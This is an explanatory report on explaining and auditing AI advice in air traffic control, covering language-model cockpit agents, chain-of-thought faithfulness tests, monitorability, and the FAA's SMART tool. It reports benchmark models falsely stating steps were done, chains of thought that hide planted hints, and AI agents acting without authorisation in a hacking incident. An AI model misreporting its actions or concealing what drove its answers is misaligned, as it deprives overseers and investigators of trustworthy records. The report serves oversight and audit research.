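In *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, Hamm (2026) tested explanations of learned agents on 26 people from industry and research. One display used Shapley values to mark the aircraft that most influenced a decision, and another mapped where the advice would change. A third agent used readable rules to show whether it was following the route or avoiding traffic. Participants understood the agents 19 to 61 percent better, depending on the task, while their trust rose by only 0.22. This suggests that explanations need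 not lead to over-reliance, but the thesis abstract does not report whether participants caught bad advice.

In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked eight controllers when they would want an explanation of a conflict-resolution tool's advice. Seven did not need one when they already agreed with the advice. Five thought explanations would not help if they distrusted the tool. All eight wanted an explanation for writing a report afterwards, although they ranked report writing among the least important of the 11 purposes they discussed.

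That demand suits an investigator, but the controllers had mixed reasons for it. Some wanted to learn how a conflict had developed and what they could have done better. Two saw another use, and one said that "AI could write it in a way that protects me". A report written to protect the controller might be clear and well argued but leave out advice the controller had ignored.

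## Language-model agents and whether their written reasoning is evidence

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can write its own explanation, whereas developers of a conflict-resolution network have to add one afterwards. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on all the text so far. A language-model agent can also call tools, which are ordinary programs that fetch data or carry out an action. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning may leave out the factor that decided the answer, even though it looks like exactly what an investigator needs.

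Some language models give no reasons for their actions. *Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents*, a NASA study by Xue, Verma and colleagues, describes a small language model trained to steer a simulated aircraft past five others. Its instructions allowed only a number as output, from −1 for a left turn to 1 for a right turn. It reached its destination without a collision in 94.8 percent of runs, compared with 96.1 percent for an ordinary neural network, and its output explained its turns no better than the network's did.

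### Advising the pilot or working the switches

*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes a research tool of the same name that advises the pilot of a simulated Airbus A320. When the pilot asks for help or a warning goes off, the tool collects flight data, warning messages, and the weather and runways at nearby airports. It also searches the aircraft's manuals for the ten most relevant passages. A language model, GPT-4o, receives all of this and writes the advice. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the arrangement is human-in-the-loop.

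In one of two test scenarios, fuel became unbalanced between the wings on a flight from Miami to San Francisco. The LeRAAT tool identified a possible leak and ranked airports for a diversion by runway length, weather and distance. The three professional pilots who tried the tool valued this advice most, but wanted it to have more data on runway directions and the official notices that report hazards and closures. The test was too small to show how often the advice is right.

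*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models more authority. It tested 12 models on emergencies in two light aircraft, a Cessna 172S and a twin-engined Piper. A simulated captain flies the aircraft while the model operates the switches. The captain never intervenes after the first instruction, so every setting takes effect without approval or veto. Four of the model's 12 tools let it list, read and set cockpit equipment and end the task, and the other eight look up information such as weather reports. The test does not supply the aircraft's handbook, so the model has to recall the emergency procedures.

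Each model attempted 73 tasks three times. A run succeeded only if the model met every goal and broke no safety rule. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6 percent of runs but succeeded all three times on only 53.4 percent of tasks. Across all models, two thirds of the failed runs achieved the critical goals but missed some other required step. OpenAI has since released a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, so the best score may be out of date.

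Models can also sound competent when they are not. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in the role of controller, using a radio conversation from a real flight around San Francisco Bay. At one point a model answered "Roger", a normal reply for a controller, when it should have ended radar service and passed the aircraft to the next control tower. The paper concluded that the models reliably reproduced the form of controllers' speech but fell short on its operational content.

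### One heading change, step by step

An older agent shows most clearly which steps leave evidence. Andriuškevičius and Sun (2024), in *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning*, connected language models to an air traffic simulator, where they resolved conflicts with no human involved. The best version, based on GPT-4o, resolved 119 of 120. In one published example, three aircraft are converging:

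| Step | What happens | What an investigator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The agent receives its role, the separation rules and a request to resolve conflicts | Checkable trace: the exact text |
| Retrieved document (only in versions with a library of past cases) | The agent searches for a similar conflict | Checkable trace: the search and the document, though a language model wrote the document |
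| First tool calls | The agent requests data on all the aircraft, then on each conflicting pair | Checkable trace: the requests and the data returned |
| Intermediate text | The agent writes about which aircraft to move | The model's own account |
| Command | The agent sends "HDG AB112 225", which turns aircraft AB112 to a heading of 225 degrees | Checkable trace: the command and the simulator's response |
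| Second check and command | A conflict remains, so the agent has aircraft AB426 descend 2,000 feet | Checkable trace |
| Answer | The agent summarises the situation and its strategy | The model's own account |

The checkable steps show what data the agent had and what it did, but not why it turned AB112 rather than another aircraft, or why it chose 225 degrees rather than 240. Unlike a conventional planner, this agent did not score a list of possible turns, so there is a record of the options it rejected only if its text mentions them.

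The text can also support a bad plan even when each sentence is reasonable. In another run, the agent told two aircraft to climb to 36,200 feet. It justified each climb by naming other aircraft that the climb would avoid, but it did not account for the two ending up at the same level. An investigator could find this mistake by comparing the two commands, without reading the reasons.

Some designs rely less on the model's written reasoning. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) describes earlier systems in which a conventional solver generates the solutions and the language model only filters or ranks them. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey of drone operations, favours keeping language models away from direct flight control and checking each intermediate product before the next stage begins. An investigator would still have to rely on the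 model's own account of why it ranked the options as it did, but would at least have the full list of options.

### Comparing the reasons with the log

An electrical fire in the AeroCopilotBench Cessna shows what written reasons can add to a log. The procedure starts with switching off the standby battery. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote that the battery "should probably stay in ARM for normal operation" and left it on, so the fire kept burning. The log contains five later readings of the warning panel, all showing the fire, but the model wrote that the warning "might just stay lit until we reset things". It opened the cabin vents, restored the power and ended the task with the warning still on.

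The log proves that the battery stayed on and that the model had read the warning. The model's written reasoning suggests that it may have applied a rule for normal flight to an emergency. A developer can test that explanation, which the log alone would not provide.

When an agent fails, its written reasoning often contains no explanation to test. Yuan and colleagues reviewed 557 failed runs by four models that display their reasoning. These runs contained 1,580 missed goals and broken safety rules, and the text gave no visible reason for 990 of them (63 percent). In some runs, the text reported a step as done when the log showed that it wasn't. Investigators should check such statements against the log, as they would a pilot's recollection.

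Where the models did give reasons, the same mistakes recurred. All four sometimes opened the vents to clear smoke while the fire was still burning, which the handbook forbids. Yuan and colleagues identified 20 tasks from scenarios in which at least three of the four models gave the same mistaken reason. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not one of the four, succeeded in 40 percent of its runs on those tasks, compared with 80 percent on 20 other tasks that the weakest models had found about equally hard. The written reasons had apparently revealed a weakness that extended to a model whose reasoning nobody had reviewed. This is good evidence that reading the reasons across many runs is useful, but it doesn't prove that a particular sentence led to a particular action.

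A model's stated reason may be true without being why it produced its output, as with the earlier message "turn right, traffic ahead". *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (2026) compares a model's explanation of a hard landing with the flight data. The model attributed the hard landing to the pilot raising the nose too late before touchdown. The data supported that explanation, but they don't show why the model classified the landing as hard.

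### Planting a hint

Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

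Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate for individual models ran from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. It also depended on the hint:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
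| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

None of these rates can be assumed to hold in a cockpit. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, nearly twice its score in the earlier one. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the newer test accepted more kinds of mention. Judging the same answers a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. Young also asked each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance and not because of the hint, leaving no influence to acknowledge.

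A more useful result for aviation is that a rough keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93 percent of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. A pilot in a hurry would normally see only the answer, and a record that kept only what the pilot saw would lose most of these mentions.

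Some suppliers hide their models' chain of thought, so it can't always be kept. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance for the finance industry, warns that organisations using these models cannot meet its strictest level of record-keeping. For important decisions, it recommends that an agent write its reasons before each tool call. This at least prevents the agent from fitting its reasons to the result.

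Developers could also plant hints in a diversion tool. In the earlier example of the sick passenger, they might add a line stating that the airline pays less for fuel at airport B. If the advice then switched from A to B but the explanation mentioned only the weather and the hospital, it would be unfaithful. None of the aviation studies described here included such a test.

### Why the text is still worth monitoring

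An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful as a warning. A monitor, which may be a person or another AI system, only needs to find signs of trouble in it often enough. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) calls such monitoring one of the most valuable tools for overseeing advanced AI. It cites a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents acted without authorisation. OpenAI has said that its monitoring would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

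The case for monitoring a model's written reasoning is strongest when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its working. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued this in a 2025 paper cited by *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026). Suppose a model has to work out how much fuel an aircraft would have left on reaching each of four airports, each with a different wind. If it can't do that without writing down the intermediate figures, a monitor has a good chance of noticing a wrong wind figure. A preference for a familiar airport needs no calculation, so it could affect the answer without appearing in the text.

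Monitors may also be better at catching suspicious influences than ordinary ones. Young cites a test on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. That pattern would be more useful to someone watching for sabotage than to an investigator asking why a tool chose airport B, because the hidden influence in that case is more likely to be mundane.

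The newest models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's system card, or safety report, for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and a much larger set of tasks that the model can complete without a chain of thought. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, but says the new model's reasoning remains legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful models. These findings rest mostly on the companies' private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat or compare.

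Developers therefore need to test whether the written reasoning is necessary for each task, and test again whenever they change the model. They could run the diversion task with the chain of thought switched off or cut short. If the model did just as well, the text would deserve less weight in an investigation. In earlier experiments of this kind on Claude models, also cited by Young, how much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied considerably from task to task.

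An investigator can treat a stated reason as a lead to check. The absence of a reason is much weaker evidence, because cheaper fuel could have affected the advice even if the chain of thought never mentions it.

### Tracing a weather report

Provenance records can establish where the information in a model's text came from, which the text itself can't. W3C PROV, a standard for such records, links three kinds of item in a graph. As *PROV-AGENT* (2025) explains, an entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process, and an agent is the person or software responsible. "Agent" is broader here than in "AI agent", since it can also mean a weather observer.

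Suppose a tool advises the crew to avoid airport A because of its 14:20 weather report. With invented details, the graph might contain:

| Item | Kind | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Observation at 14:20 | Activity | The airport's weather service was responsible |
| Weather report | Entity | The observation generated it |
| Download at 14:31 | Activity | It used the report; the tool's weather software was responsible |
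| Prompt at 14:32 | Entity | It derives from the downloaded report, the flight data and the manual passages |
| Writing of the advice | Activity | It used the prompt; a named version of the language model was responsible |
| Advice to divert to B | Entity | The writing generated it |

An investigator can follow the links back from the advice to the observation. If the weather service had issued a newer report at 14:28, the graph would show that the tool had used an old one. The links also work forwards, so if the service later discovers that a wind sensor at airport A was faulty, the airline can find every recommendation that used that sensor's readings.

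The graph shows that the report reached the model, but not whether the report affected the advice or supports what the model wrote. If the advice mentions a strong crosswind and the report gives a light one, someone has to compare the two to find the contradiction. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) proposes adding links for "supports" and "contradicts", which PROV does not directly express. Each link is a judgement, so the record should identify who or what made it.

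An operator could also alter the records after an accident. FINOS therefore recommends logs that an outside party can check for changes without special access to the supplier's systems.

### When the same prompt gives a different answer

Replay is less reliable with language models because they usually choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often they choose a token other than the most likely one. AeroCopilotBench ran each model three times on each task at a low temperature of 0.2, but 30.6 percent of the model-task combinations still had both successes and failures.

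*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) explains that a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed are not enough to make the output repeatable, though engineers often assume they are. A supplier's computers usually process several customers' requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic, and with it the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the change in rounding may alter which one the model selects, and all the text after it can then differ. The advice a crew receives could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service.

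Exact repetition is possible. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers have built software that gives the same output whatever the batch size, though it handles fewer requests per second. An airline or air traffic provider could reasonably require this from a supplier and accept the reduced capacity.

Without it, an investigator can run the prompt many times and count the answers. If 17 of 20 runs recommend airport B, the model clearly tends towards B, but those runs may give different reasons from the one the crew saw. The effects of the agent's actions are easier to reproduce. The AeroCopilotBench cockpit is deterministic, so repeating the recorded tool calls produces the same switch positions and warnings, even if the model would now make different calls.

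Because a rerun may not recreate the original text, the operator has to save more than the model and its inputs:

| What to preserve | Why |
|---|---|
| The original answer, and the chain of thought if the supplier provides it | A new run may produce different text |
| The complete prompt and the conversation so far | Earlier replies influence later ones |
| The full text of the retrieved passages | The manual may have changed since |
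| Every tool call, with its time and the data returned | The weather service may no longer hold the same report |
| The model version, temperature, random seed, and details of the computer and batch | Each can change the output |

In the controller test by Ghazanfari and colleagues, the model that answered "Roger" had repeatedly just acknowledged messages, and its input included those earlier replies. When the researchers replaced them with the real controller's replies, the model answered the same message with the correct handover and radio frequency. An investigator who had only the pilot's last message might never have reproduced the mistake.

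The operator could also save the probabilities of the leading tokens, which would show whether "airport B" was only slightly more likely than "airport A". But if the model has reasoned at length first and its chain of thought has already settled on B, the final answer may have a probability of 99 percent although the two airports were almost equally likely earlier in the reasoning.

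## The FAA's SMART tool and what is publicly known of its reasoning

Most of the learned tools described so far have run only in simulators, where researchers could save whatever they needed. SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), an AI tool that Air Space Intelligence (ASI) built for the FAA, already advises the people who manage real traffic across the United States, but much less is public about how it works.

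### What SMART predicts and who acts on it

SMART deals with traffic flow, the problem of too many flights needing the same airspace or airport at once. It does not propose turns to keep two aircraft apart. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a cloud-based platform that uses AI to analyse airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace conditions, and predict problems before flights depart. It updates its forecasts and recommendations through the day. Officials hoped it would eventually predict conditions up to six months ahead, according to FLYING's *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*.

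Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that a block of airspace can handle 15 aircraft at a time, and SMART predicts that 19 will be there at four o'clock because a storm will close the route beside it. SMART might recommend rerouting four flights or delaying their takeoff.

Planning around storms is one of SMART's main uses. Ortutay and Funk (2026) report in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* that the FAA currently blocks off bad weather in large rectangular boxes, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could safely fly through. SMART is supposed to show planners how the weather will develop so that they can use more of that airspace.

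A recommendation passes through several hands, as Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, describes:

1. FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the agency's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia.
2. The command centre passes them to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace.
3. Local managers decide whether to act on them.

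Humans therefore remain in the loop, and they usually have far longer to decide than a controller with a few seconds to veto a turn. But the specialists who work with SMART's display are not the managers who make the decision. If a manager receives only "reroute these four flights", without the storm forecast or the figure of 19 aircraft, the manager can't check the reasoning, however good the display in Washington is. The FAA's public descriptions do not specify whether managers receive the reasons along with the advice.

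### From three airports to the whole country

The FAA announced the contract on 22 June 2026. Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) put it at $875 million over 12 years. The contract covers both SMART and a larger system, Flow Management Data and Services, though news reports often give the full amount as the price of SMART. The FAA's announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), describes the larger system as the new backbone of the command centre and SMART as an enhancement within it, and gives no separate price for SMART.

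Limited use began on 21 September with flights at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington, the three main Washington-area airports. On 10 November, 50 days later, the FAA extended the tool to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres. Members of Congress had understood that a 90-day evaluation, running until about 20 December, would come first. A week before the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had promised "a slow roll into the airspace" for AI (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*).

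To support the expansion, the FAA reported that 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help, saving an average of about 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is between three and four flights a day, and about 30 hours saved in total. The figures may well be right, but the FAA did not explain in the announcement how it calculated them. The time saved depends on the route and delay assumed for each flight without SMART. The FAA also did not report how many recommendations managers rejected, or whether the reroutes delayed other flights.

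According to Ortutay and Funk, the FAA credited SMART with cutting 42 minutes from a flight between Tampa and Dallas, although neither city is near Washington, where the trial took place. There may be a simple explanation, and a published record of that recommendation would provide it.

Advice that prevents congestion also removes the best evidence of whether the forecast was right. If managers reroute four of the 19 aircraft, 15 turn up, and nobody can tell whether all 19 would have come. An auditor would learn more from cases where managers rejected the advice, because the auditor can then compare the forecast with the traffic that arrived. The log therefore needs to include recommendations that nobody followed.

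### Documented facts and assurances

| Question | What is public | What does not appear to be public |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in? | About 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic and controller staffing | The full list, how old each stream may be, and what happens when one fails |
| How does it reach a recommendation? | An AI engine combines the data and predicts where demand will exceed capacity | The kind of model, its training data, and how it weighs delay against fuel |
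| What do users see? | A picture of where aircraft are going, how much traffic the system can handle, and likely trouble spots | Whether it shows reasons, confidence or rejected options |
| What does the system log? | Nothing specific | Whether it saves inputs, software versions, recommendations and managers' responses |
| Who can inspect it? | Nothing specific | What access auditors, accident investigators and staff have |
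| How did the FAA test it? | The savings on 180 flights | Test reports, error rates, and performance in severe weather or an outage |

The FAA may have good records on all these points. Congress and the public can't yet tell.

ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, offered assurances about human control, telling NPR that "the AI does the math" and that the human operators "are the decider, they are the judge", in remarks quoted by Ortutay and Funk. The published chain of approval supports his claim that humans decide, but it does not establish that they have enough information to judge the maths.

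Duffy has said that the department's tools differ from advanced general-purpose AI and will not rely on "the most complicated AI". His statement is relevant to the common worry that SMART might hallucinate, as language models do when they present invented information as fact. If SMART uses ordinary forecasting models, it is unlikely to invent a weather report, but it could still predict 19 aircraft when only 12 will come. These two faults need different tests, so the FAA would make its case stronger by naming the kind of model SMART uses.

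### Concerns and replies

On 13 October, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that more than two dozen lawmakers had asked the FAA to pause the Washington trial. They had seen no safety evaluations or test reports and knew of no effort to train staff. They asked which models SMART used and whether staff could override a recommendation after local managers had accepted it. They also asked whether the FAA recorded each recommendation and its outcome in the National Traffic Management Log, which is close to asking for an auditable explanation.

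In a separate letter the same day, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the software. Johnsson (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*, reports that the lawmakers wanted the office to review how the FAA had assessed the risks. Such an audit could examine records that the FAA has not published. The letter also said that frontline safety staff apparently had little or no input into SMART's development.

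Ortutay and Funk report no position on SMART from the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association. The union has warned for more than a decade about staff shortages, which matter here because a tired or overloaded planner has less time to question a recommendation. Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official, told Ortutay and Funk that there has "got to be a way to verify and validate" what the system is doing, and that people should not trust it until it has proved itself repeatedly.

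Officials mainly reply that SMART only advises. According to the fact sheet, controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated. Early in the project, a participant told Ogozalek and Pawlyk (*How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*, 2026) that it was not focused on "safety critical functions".

This is a good answer to the fear that software will steer aircraft into each other, but a less convincing reason to ask for little evidence. If SMART underestimates demand, or sends too many flights through a gap between storms, controllers have to sort out crowded airspace at short notice. They would probably manage, but the advice would have reduced the safety margin.

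FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford defended the tool in more general terms. The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool* quotes him as saying, "We'll make much better decisions if we have better decision-making tools." According to Pope, the FAA's announcement of the national expansion did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

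On 24 November, two weeks after the expansion, 24 House Democrats wrote that they had "yet to receive any substantive information" proving that the FAA had properly validated the system. Ryan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* that they asked for a reply by 30 November with the validation data and the safeguards against an outage. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against FAA employees who had questioned the pace of deployment. If it occurred, such retaliation would be a problem for auditing as well as for the staff, because the people who use a tool every day are often the first to notice its mistakes.

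### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after SMART went national, the FAA stopped departures at every US airport. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the technical problem began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. The stop lasted about five hours, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. It was the first nationwide stop since January 2023, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026).

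In its first statement, the FAA blamed communication issues affecting several en-route centres (Altman and Rogoway, 2026, *FAA Orders Ground Stop For All Flights Across The U.S*). Sources told CBS News that an update to the network that connects the air traffic control system had caused a reboot, a crash and an outage (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026).

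The timing made people suspect SMART. ASI said the cause was not "the SMART system, any product of ASI or our integration with FAA and ATC". The Homeland Security secretary and the heads of the Transportation Department and the FAA also saw no connection. According to Ryan, the FAA's stated reason is that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

The denials are probably correct. A faulty network update would explain the outage without SMART, and two events three days apart are often unrelated. But the FAA's reason addresses only one way SMART could have contributed, by sending bad data to controllers' systems. Systems that exchange no data can still share a network, and engineers sometimes change a network to make room for a new system. ASI's wording is broader and covers the integration, but ASI has an obvious interest in SMART being cleared.

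These records would settle it:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Change request for the network update | What engineers changed, who asked for it, and whether it had anything to do with SMART |
| Time-stamped logs from the network equipment | Which device failed first, and what it was doing |
| Map of SMART's connections | Whether it shared links or servers with the equipment that failed |
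| SMART's own activity log for that afternoon | Whether it was sending or requesting unusual amounts of data |
| Laboratory test of the same update, with and without SMART's traffic | Whether the outage happens without SMART |

The change request alone might settle the question for most people if it dated from before the SMART contract and concerned routine maintenance. The FAA has published statements and a set of questions and answers, but none of the underlying records appears to be public.

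A later replay of the 2023 British flight-planning failure showed that part of the official account was wrong, which is a reason to want the records even when an official account is plausible.

### Testing, monitoring and explanation in US policy

The FAA set out its general approach in 2024, in the first version of its non-binding roadmap for AI safety assurance. The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. The FAA can assess a learned system as it would any other fixed version of software, then monitor its performance and assess the next version. A learning system needs assurance throughout its use, which is much harder.

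The roadmap also favours starting with lower-risk uses and building on experience. It warns against personifying AI, because people might then treat the software as responsible for a decision when responsibility belongs to its designers and users. It has no counterpart to EASA's 19 explainability objectives, and relies mainly on evidence of safe performance before and during service.

SMART partly fits this approach because it starts with planning advice, which is lower-risk than direct control of aircraft. Its expansion from three airports to 22 centres in 50 days fits less well, unless the FAA learned more from the trial than it has published.

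In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires extra safeguards when federal agencies use "high-impact" AI, a category that includes traffic control systems. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact with an independent review, train operators, monitor the systems in service and provide for human oversight. An agency can obtain a waiver or determine that a use is not high-impact.

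Whether SMART is determined to be high-impact could depend on how much people rely on its advice. The memorandum defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, including on safety. The FAA could argue that local managers weigh SMART's advice against many other factors, but that argument is weak if they accept nearly every recommendation. A log of their responses would show how often they do. Lawmakers asked the Transportation Department for its determination, but it does not appear to have published one.

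Neither policy requires a reason for each recommendation. This order of priorities is defensible for traffic flow, because the FAA can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened. The memorandum allows an agency without access to a supplier's code, model or data to test the system by sending it inputs and observing the outputs. Such tests can show how often SMART predicts an overload correctly, but not why it chose those four flights on a particular afternoon. To explain that choice, an investigator would need ASI or the FAA to have kept the inputs and the software version that produced it.

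## One recommendation documented in full

No complete record of a SMART recommendation is public, so the conflict, tool, aircraft and times in this example are invented. Readers can check the arithmetic with a calculator.

### Two aircraft and one crossing point

Aircraft A is flying north and aircraft B east, both level at 35,000 feet. Each has a ground speed of 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. At 10:15:00, A is 40 miles from the point where their paths cross, and B is 44 miles from it. The controller must keep them at least 5 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

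After t minutes, A is 40 − 8t miles from the crossing point and B is 44 − 8t. Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance d between them:

d² = (40 − 8t)² + (44 − 8t)²

The aircraft would be closest after 5.25 minutes, when A is two miles past the crossing point and B is two miles short of it. The distance between them would then be √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 miles. Without a change, they would be less than 5 miles apart for about 44 seconds.

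The tool advises slowing B by 40 knots at once. When two aircraft cross at right angles at different speeds, their closest approach is

|a × v(B) − b × v(A)| ÷ √(v(A)² + v(B)²)

Here a and b are the distances of A and B from the crossing point, and v(A) and v(B) are their speeds. With B at 440 knots, the numerator is 44 × 480 − 40 × 440 = 3,520 and the denominator is 651. The result is 5.4 miles, and B passes behind A.

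To reach this advice, the tool first uses a learned component to predict each aircraft's ground speed from its radar track, its type and the wind. Ordinary software then generates eight options, four for each aircraft: climb 1,000 feet, descend 1,000 feet, slow by 20 knots or slow by 40 knots. A filter removes any option that an aircraft cannot fly or that leads into an occupied level. The tool scores the rest by closest approach.

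### The record

| Field | Entry | How an auditor would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep A and B at least 5 miles apart with the smallest change to either flight | Compare it with the approved requirement and the scoring formula in the software |
| Authority to act | Human-on-the-loop; the sector controller could stop the clearance until 10:15:20 | Look up the settings and the duty roster for that time |
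| Time and version | 10:15:00; version 3.2, with digital fingerprints of the model and settings files | Compute the fingerprints again from the archived files |
| Inputs | Radar positions, 4 seconds old, moved forward to 10:15:00; wind forecast, 2 hours old; weights sent by the airlines, 3 hours old | Get the same data from the radar station, the weather service and the airlines |
| Assumptions | B reaches 440 knots at once; A stays at 480; both hold their tracks; the wind matches the forecast | Compare them with what the aircraft did and with normal performance |
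| ODD status and confidence | Inside the ODD; 93 percent confidence that each predicted speed is right to within 5 knots | Rerun the monitor, and count how often past predictions at 93 percent were right |
| Constraints and trade-offs | 5-mile minimum; occupied levels closed; B reaches the crossing point 30 seconds later | Repeat the calculation |
| Excluded options | Seven, each with its score or the rule that removed it; turns never generated | Replay the case, and read the design documents for what the tool can generate |
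| Expected outcome | Closest approach of 5.4 miles at 10:20:27 | Measure it on the radar recording |
| What the controller saw and did | A two-line message from 10:15:01; no key pressed; talking to another aircraft from 10:15:03 to 10:15:14 | Play the screen and voice recordings |

An auditor should start with the entries that evidence from outside the tool can confirm. The radar station, the weather service and the voice recorder have their own copies of the data, so a mistake in the tool's log would show up as a mismatch. The goal and the constraints are harder to check this way, because the supplier wrote both the software and the documents that describe it.

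Suppose the radar recording shows that the aircraft passed 4.8 miles apart instead of the predicted 5.4. The auditor repeats the arithmetic and finds no mistake. The positions were right and the software was the approved version, so the difference must come from the assumptions.

### What the assumptions were worth

B has to slow by at least 34 knots to stay 5 miles from A, so the advice leaves a margin of only 6 knots. Small departures from the assumptions use it up:

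| What differs from the record | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.4 miles |
| B slows by 30 knots instead of 40 | 4.7 miles |
| B slows 20 seconds late, because the tool waits for a veto | 5.2 miles |
| B slows steadily over two minutes, starting at once | 4.9 miles |
| B waits 20 seconds, then slows steadily over two minutes | 4.8 miles |
| A is 5 knots slower than predicted, and B 5 knots faster | 4.8 miles |
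| B's position is 12 seconds older than A's, and the tool does not correct for it | 4.2 miles |

The 30-knot case could happen even if the crew follows the instruction. SKYbrary's *Basic Controller Techniques* (2025), a guide from an aviation safety website, advises controllers to express speeds at this height in steps of 0.01 Mach, each worth about 6 knots, so a 40-knot reduction becomes 0.07 Mach. Under the FAA's *Section 7. Speed Adjustment*, part of the US rules for controllers, pilots should stay within 10 knots or 0.02 Mach of an assigned speed. A crew that used the whole Mach tolerance would slow by only 0.05 Mach, or 30 knots.

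The assumption that B slows at once is worse because it is never true. According to the FAA's rules, speed adjustments "are not achieved instantaneously", and SKYbrary gives the usual time as a few minutes. The assumption also contradicts the tool's 20-second wait for a veto. That wait and a two-minute slowdown together account for the 4.8 miles on the radar recording.

Conflict tools often depend on predicted speed. A proposal the FAA published would have had jets in two Pacific oceanic regions report any variation of 10 knots or 0.02 Mach from their planned speed, because control software uses expected airspeed to project each jet's position.

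The confidence figure did not show the risk of losing separation. It covered each speed prediction separately, but two 5-knot errors in opposite directions are enough to reduce separation below the 5-mile minimum. It also left out how quickly B would respond. A more useful figure would have been the chance of keeping at least 5 miles, with a note of which uncertainties it included.

An auditor who read two fields together might have found another problem. The tool rejected a climb for B because B was too heavy, but it did not account for that weight when it assumed B would promptly lose 40 knots. According to SKYbrary, a heavily loaded aircraft at a high level may have very little ability to change speed.

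### Three kinds of excluded option

The full list of options is short enough to print:

| Option | Given to A | Given to B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.8 miles | 2.8 miles |
| Climb 1,000 feet | Removed: too heavy | Removed: too heavy |
| Descend 1,000 feet | Removed: aircraft C is at that level | Removed: aircraft C is at that level |
| Slow by 20 knots | 1.6 miles | 4.1 miles |
| Slow by 40 knots | 0.25 miles | 5.4 miles (advised) |
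| Turn | Never generated | Never generated |

The descent for A broke a rule because a third aircraft, C, was due to pass the crossing point at 34,000 feet at about the same time. An investigator can check this against C's radar track. If C was really at 33,000 feet, the filter worked correctly on a wrong input, and the data feed needs repair.

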